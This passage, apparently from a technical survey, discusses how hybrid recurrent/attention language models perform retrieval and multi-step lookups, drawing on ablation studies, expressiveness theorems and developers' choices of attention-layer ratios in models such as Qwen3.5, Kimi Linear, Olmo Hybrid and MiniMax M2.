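If a hybrid model can't retrieve without attention, then attention is necessary for retrieval, but it may not be sufficient, and other layers may contribute too. Qwen3.5-9B also retrieves almost nothing without its first recurrent layer, even though all its attention layers are still there, so neither result shows that one component is solely responsible for retrieval.

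*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found the same symmetry on ordinary benchmarks. Qwen3.5-0.8B's MMLU score fell from 48.9% to 25.0% without its 18 recurrent layers and to 21.4% without its six attention layers, both about chance. Its GSM8K score fell to zero in both cases. Deleting equal numbers of random layers lowered average benchmark scores just as much, so a collapse after such a large deletion is weak evidence of what the deleted layers were for.

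The models in the two retrieval studies do not overlap, so one could suspect that RecurrentGemma simply works differently from Qwen. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, provide evidence against this. They studied questions that take two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first find Alice and then use her name as the key for the second lookup. (The prompts for this experiment used letter codes and numbers instead of names and places.)

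Kale and colleagues gave RecurrentGemma-9B a story whose key was Alice. They replaced the output of the recurrent layer just below the main attention layer with that layer's output from a story whose key was Bob, then measured how strongly the model favoured each person's location. The swap produced 39% of the effect of a complete switch to Bob and left 70% of the original effect for Alice. Swapping the output of a lower recurrent layer had almost no effect. So a recurrent layer helps determine what attention looks up, even though the model scores zero on the needle test without attention.

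They found a similar handoff in three other hybrids. In Nemotron-H, eight of the 32 heads in the main attention layer alone reproduced nearly all of the key's effect on the answer, so the lookup was concentrated in a few heads. This agrees with the earlier finding that attention does most of the aggregation in hybrids.

Retrieval isn't always exclusive to attention even in this narrower sense. Kale and colleagues edited the memory of the recurrent layers above the last attention layer, swapping Alice's and Bob's locations. In four of seven hybrids, this shifted the odds towards the swapped location by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. RecurrentGemma-9B showed no such effect. The shift was normally too small to change the model's first choice, because attention had already given the original answer a large lead. When the last attention layer's contribution at the final token was left out in Nemotron-H,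 the swapped location became the first choice 22 percentage points more often.

Michalak and Abreu's conclusion therefore needs to be narrower. In most hybrids tested, attention performs nearly all exact lookup, but it depends on recurrent layers for usable representations of the text and for a query that matches the information needed.

### What leaving a head intact must mean

The ginger prompt is an example of an untouched head failing because its query is wrong. The weights of the attention heads in layer 19 are unchanged, and the cache still contains the ginger entry. But after the swap, the layer puts 78% of its attention on the banana entry, so the heads retrieve banana's value and the model outputs it.

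An engineer who wants to leave a head intact while changing the rest of a model therefore has to preserve more than the head. Three conditions have to hold:

1. The head's weights are unchanged.
2. Its inputs are usable. The residual stream at the current position has to produce a query for the right item, and the head must have access to earlier positions whose keys match that query and whose values contain the information it needs.
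3. Later layers can read its output and use it for the answer.

Keeping a head's weights satisfies only the first condition. The copied Address output breaks the second condition on the query side, and removing the gather head from pruned Llama broke it on the key and value side.

The third condition is easy to overlook because it can fail even when a head's own attention pattern looks normal. When *Who Asks, Who Answers* cut off Qwen3.5-9B directly after layer 19, the model recovered only 67% of its retrieval accuracy above chance, although everything below the cut was original. The paper suggests that the final output layer may not be able to decode the representation at that depth. A conversion could cause a similar failure if the replacement layers above a head add much larger vectors or require information in a different form.

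Layers from another model can also supply the inputs. The researchers took the Address layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B and put them into Granite 4.0-1B, an independently trained hybrid with a different recurrent design. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' residual streams and changed neither model's weights. Granite's accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when its own Address layers were missing and 24% when a linear map replaced them. This is encouraging for conversion because it suggests that a different recurrent component can learn to produce a query that existing attention heads can use. But the task was a lookup in an eight-entry dictionary, which is far easier than preparing the right query at every step of a long answer.

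To check the second condition, one could run the original and modified models on the same prompt, then recompute a head's attention with the query from one and the keys from the other, much as *Who Asks, Who Answers* did. If attention to the right entry drops only with the modified model's query, that would point to the layers that process the question. If it drops only with the modified model's keys, that would point to the layers that represent the text. Accuracy can't replace this check, because Qwen3.5-9B still answered every question in the main prompt format correctly with its Address layers removed, even though the share of layer 19's attention on the right entry fell from 83% to 6%.

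## Multi-step reasoning and the design of current hybrid models

Most of the retrieval tests described so far, including the eight-entry dictionary, require only one lookup. Many questions, such as where Alice's ball is, require several, each depending on the result of the previous one. A hybrid with enough attention for one lookup may not have enough for two, because the second can't start until the first has finished.

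### Two lookups, one after the other

Theorists study this problem as function composition. The task is to compute $f_1(f_2(\ldots f_m(x)))$ for a given $x$, where each of the $m$ functions maps every number from 1 to $n$ to a number in the same range. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) writes each function as a list of its $n$ values, joins the lists and puts $x$ at the end.

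Suppose $n = 4$, the values of $f_1$ are 3, 1, 4, 2, the values of $f_2$ are 3, 4, 1, 2, and $x = 1$. The input is then 3 1 4 2 3 4 1 2 1. The first entry of the second list gives $f_2(1) = 3$, and the third entry of the first list gives $f_1(3) = 4$, which is the answer.

In one full-attention layer, the last token can attend to the right entry of the second list and fetch the 3. It can't use the 3 as a query in the same layer, because every head in a layer computes its query from the same input. A second full-attention layer can use it to fetch the 4. (The model can also work ahead. While it reads the second list, the entry 3 can fetch $f_1(3) = 4$, and the last token then only has to pick up the 4. This takes two layers as well.)

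If the model has only one full-attention layer, one of the two lookups has to use a recurrent layer's fixed-size state. Since $x$ comes last, the recurrent layers can't pick out the needed entry in advance, so they would have to store most of a list.

Writing out the steps avoids this problem. If the model writes the 3 as a token, that token enters the network at the first layer, and the same attention layer can do the second lookup. Most of the theorems on hybrids concern models that answer without writing any steps.

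### What the theorems prove

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, study a harder variant called $L$-sequential function composition. From the second function on, each step also needs a piece of information that appears only at the end of the prompt, so the model can't work ahead. A transformer with $L+1$ full-attention layers can solve this task, and the size it needs grows very slowly with the length of the prompt. A hybrid with $L-1$ full-attention layers can't solve it whenever

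$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L-2}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads per layer, $d$ their dimension, $p$ the number of bits per number and $n$ the length of the prompt. This holds even if $2^{3L^2}$ linear-attention layers follow each full-attention layer. For $L = 2$, one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 linear ones fails where three full-attention layers succeed. The proof covers every linear attention that works as a recurrence, including Mamba and Gated DeltaNet.

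The two models in this comparison differ in their number of full-attention layers. An ordinary transformer with $L$ layers fails too, and a hybrid with $L+1$ full-attention layers should succeed, since its linear layers can pass their input on unchanged. So the theorem shows that even a huge number of linear layers can't make up for missing full-attention layers, but not that hybrids with enough full attention are weaker than transformers.

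The inequality also requires prompts far longer than any real model could process. For $L = 2$, the exponent is 1/1,024. With 32 heads of 128 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, $Hdp$ is 65,536, so the theorem would apply only to prompts of more than $10^{4900}$ tokens. Ye and colleagues say that the task is theoretical and that its practical implications need testing.

Eitan and colleagues prove a much stronger bound for a single block, which has one full-attention layer and any number of recurrent layers before and after it. To compose two functions, the block needs

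$$p\, d\, (L_{\text{post}} + 1) = \Omega(\sqrt{n})$$

where $d$ is now the width of the block, $L_{\text{post}}$ is the number of recurrent layers after the attention layer, and $n$ is the length of each list. The symbol $\Omega$ means that the left side must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. With 16-bit numbers, a width of 4,096 and three later layers, the left side is 262,144. If the unstated constant is about one, the bound would start to matter for lists of about 70 billion entries. It also applies to one block, whereas real hybrids stack several, each with its own full-attention layer.

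Another theorem shows that recurrent layers can add abilities that attention lacks. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li, et al., 2026) defines a task called state-based recall, in which a program creates a long list of bits, sets five variables to positions in the list, and swaps the variables' values many times. The model must then output the bit at the position stored in the variable `a`. A hybrid can track the swaps with recurrent layers and then fetch the bit with attention. A purely recurrent model can't solve the task for every length, because its fixed-size state can't store an arbitrarily long list. A transformer of fixed depth can't either, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory ($\mathsf{TC}^0 \ne \mathsf{NC}^1$).

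The proof needs a version of Gated DeltaNet that can swap two stored items. For each new key $k$, the ordinary version multiplies its state by $I - \beta k k^{\top}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta$ is close to 1, this replaces two entries with their average. Merrill and colleagues double the second term, which swaps the two entries instead. Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear don't use this change, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

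The practical value of better variable tracking is also uncertain. Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid and compared it with Olmo 3, a similar transformer. If variable tracking limited performance on ordinary programming tasks, the hybrid should have a clear lead in code. After all stages of base training, the hybrid scored 32.4 to Olmo 3's 30.9 on the main coding tests, but 16.8 to Olmo 3's 17.7 on a held-out set of programming problems.

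*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) extends this line of work to models that write out their intermediate steps. Its lower bounds for transformers don't depend on an unproven conjecture.

### Two lookups in trained models

A model may not learn everything that a theorem shows it can represent. Eitan and colleagues trained small blocks, each with one full-attention layer and four layers that use less compute, on lists of 25 to 30 numbers. The block with linear attention was right 99.97% of the time for one function, 57.8% for two and 15.0% for three. The block with 32-token sliding windows was right 99.99%, 85.2% and 59.9% of the time. These lists are far shorter than the length at which the $\sqrt{n}$ bound would matter, so the failures probably have more to do with training than with capacity.

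Eitan and colleagues also propose a remedy called MuRA, which lets the later layers follow chains of attention through the one existing cache. A chain starts at the last token, goes to the entries that token attends to most, then to the entry each of those attends to most, and so on. With two hops, a block got 99.3% of two-function compositions right, and with four hops it got all compositions of up to four functions right. They tested MuRA only on this synthetic task.

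Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested models trained on ordinary text. The main study has 64 transformers and recurrent models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then pairs each with a new person born in the same year. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of" without writing out intermediate steps. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

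Outside the main study, Allen-Zhu also trained hybrids with different proportions of attention. Some alternated attention and recurrent layers, some ran the two in parallel, and some used learned gates. None could do the task reliably, but the paper gives no scores for these runs.

This result doesn't show a weakness of hybrids, because the pure transformers hardly did better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained only the statements, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were mixed in. The smaller transformers and all the recurrent models stayed within five points of guessing. Nearly every model scored too close to chance for the test to rank architectures. Other hybrids evidently learn to chain lookups, since Kale and colleagues traced the key from one lookup to the next in several released models.

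However, the same models differed clearly on a single lookup when the context included unrelated text. Given only five people's birth years and asked for one, every model was right at least 99% of the time. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, the best 8-billion-parameter recurrent model scored 68.2%, while both transformers of that size stayed above 97%. Five names and years fit easily into the recurrent state, so Allen-Zhu suspects that these models are slow to learn what to keep. The problem did not show up in standard benchmarks, where the recurrent models' average over 13 tests matched or beat that of ordinary transformers in almost every case.

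This gap also matters for multi-step reasoning. A model that first writes down whose birth year Bob shares turns one hard question into two lookups. It must then get both right, and small error rates compound over a long answer.

### How developers choose the number of attention layers

Developers of large hybrids mostly choose the number of full-attention layers by trial. Han, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Every Attention Matters* how they did this for Ring-linear, a family of open reasoning models. They divided the layers into equal groups, each with $M$ linear-attention layers followed by one full-attention layer. They trained models with different values of $M$ and fitted curves that predict training loss from the amount of computation.

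The hybrids had lower loss than the pure transformer, and $M = 7$ did well at large budgets. Han and colleagues chose $M = 4$ for a 16-billion-parameter model and $M = 7$ for a 104-billion-parameter one. The smaller model has 20 layers and the larger one 32, so both have four full-attention layers. The number of full-attention layers matters more than the ratio $M$ for a chain of lookups in a single pass.

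Average loss is a poor measure of retrieval. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that linear models fell behind mainly on the roughly 1.7% of tokens that complete a rare sequence seen earlier in the text. A deficit of 0.2 nats on those tokens raises the average loss by only 0.0034 nats. Han and colleagues lowered the average loss by about as much (0.004 nats) just by adding rotary position embedding to their linear layers, so a small improvement elsewhere can hide a loss of retrieval.

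Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot, combines full-attention layers with recurrent layers that use Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports its developers' test of different ratios of the two. Perplexity was 5.77 with full attention only, 5.66 with equal numbers of each layer, 5.65 with three recurrent layers per attention layer, and 5.70 with seven. The difference in loss between three and seven is less than 0.01 nats.

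The finished model has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them per token. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it beat a full-attention model with the same training recipe on every task evaluated, while using up to 75% less cache. The paper also reports better results in reinforcement learning, where answers are long. This is good evidence that a hybrid can match a transformer overall, though the results don't measure dependent lookups separately.

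*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) measured retrieval directly in 72 smaller models. The share of full attention hardly affected language modelling but did affect recall, and the study recommends three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer. Choosing a design by common-sense tests would have led to a different recommendation, because among the models with 340 million parameters, the Gated DeltaNet version with the best average on those tests had no full attention.

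Several newer models use similar ratios. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the layout of Qwen3.5, and Raschka gives the ratio for Ling 2.5 in *hybrid attention*. According to Kimi, the open model K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and also uses Kimi Delta Attention. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes the order of K3's layers.

| Model | Recurrent layers per full-attention layer | Kind of recurrent layer |
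| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 | 4 | Lightning attention |
| Ring-flash-linear-2.0 | 7 | Lightning attention |
| Kimi Linear | about 3 | Kimi Delta Attention |
| Olmo Hybrid | 3 | Gated DeltaNet with swaps |
| Qwen3.5 | 3 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | Kimi Delta Attention |
| Ling 2.5 | 7 | Lightning attention |

*What Broke & Why* says the Kimi, Olmo and Qwen teams reached the three-to-one ratio independently. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Merrill and colleagues got their ratio by replacing the sliding-window layers of Olmo 3, which already made up three-quarters of that model. The two designs with seven recurrent layers also show that developers haven't settled on a single ratio.

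Neither the Ring-linear curves nor the Kimi Linear test involved head-level interpretability. In all seven models, each layer is either entirely recurrent or entirely full attention, and the full-attention layers come at roughly regular intervals. That makes sense for a model trained from scratch, because there are no retrieval heads to find before training, and they can form in whichever layers have full attention. Converting a trained model means working with heads that already exist, and HydraHead lost hard reasoning when it kept fewer of them.

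### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built its M1 model mostly from lightning attention but used full attention throughout M2, which it released in October 2025. Its engineers reported that their hybrids had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks but were clearly worse at complex multi-step reasoning at larger scale. The software for linear attention was also less mature, with problems in storing the state at low precision, reusing the cache for shared prompts, and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

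The engineers considered individual heads when they tried to convert a full-attention model to use sliding windows in some layers. They found that retrieval and induction heads had formed early in pretraining and that further training could hardly change them. Keeping full attention for those heads would have helped, but they thought it nearly impossible to find them all. This is a developer's account of its own experience, not a controlled comparison, and Kimi Linear's results with long answers suggest otherwise. It is still a rare case of a large developer considering the head-by-head approach and rejecting it.

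As a compromise, sparse attention keeps the model's whole cache but has each token read only the blocks that look most relevant, so it saves more time than memory. Ye and colleagues also prove a limit for this design. Their task is to decide, for each number in a list, whether adding some earlier number to it gives a multiple of a given value. A full-attention layer can do this with one three-dimensional head, but the size of a single sparse layer must grow in proportion to its block length. The result doesn't cover models with several layers.

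### Sliding windows against linear attention added after training

Developers who can't train a model from scratch have to choose a replacement for the attention they remove from an existing one. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compares two options. The first is linear attention that other researchers added to trained models, usually with further training on 20 million to 100 billion tokens. The second is a sliding window with four attention sinks, which needs no further training.

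On six short benchmarks, models with a 64-token window kept 99.0% of the original models' average score and beat the linear versions in 9 of 11 comparisons. In one of those nine, QwQ-32B's scores with the window are identical to the original's on all six tests, which looks like a copying error. Most of these tests have short questions, so even a small window cuts off little of the text. On MMLU, where the prompt also contained five worked examples, the models with the window kept 93.2% of the original score.

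Longer tasks show how much both methods lose. The table gives percentages for two of the five models that Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues tested this way. HumanEval consists of programming problems, and the last column averages results on four kinds of long-text task from RULER.

| Model | Attention | GSM8K | HumanEval | RULER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Full | 75.6 | 64.0 | 98.6 |
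| | 64-token window | 0.0 | 12.8 | 4.0 |
| | 512-token window | 41.7 | 39.6 | 22.7 |
| | Linear (QRWKV7) | 29.6 | 45.1 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 50.8 | 34.8 | 98.9 |
| | 64-token window | 2.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| | 512-token window | 49.2 | 36.0 | 24.5 |
| | Linear (LoLCATs) | 0.6 | 14.0 | 0.9 |

The 64-token window that did well on short questions fails almost completely on GSM8K. With a 512-token window, Llama solves nearly as many problems as with full attention, while Qwen loses almost half its score. No method comes close to full attention on RULER. The linear version of Qwen also writes better code than the version with the larger window. The window is still the better choice overall, but only among methods that give up access to distant text.

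Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues left out hybrids that keep some full attention, so the comparison doesn't show which replacement works better in the other heads when a few keep full attention. Windowed attention has a practical advantage in such hybrids because those other heads can use it without retraining, as in DuoAttention.

Training from scratch can reverse the order. Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 both use full attention in a quarter of their layers. The remaining layers use Gated DeltaNet in Olmo Hybrid and 4,096-token attention windows in Olmo 3, so comparing the models mostly tests Gated DeltaNet against windows. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens. After both models were extended to longer texts with the same method, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3, but it was three points behind at 4,000 tokens. Each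 Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 MiB of memory, compared with 16 MiB for a window layer with eight KV heads.
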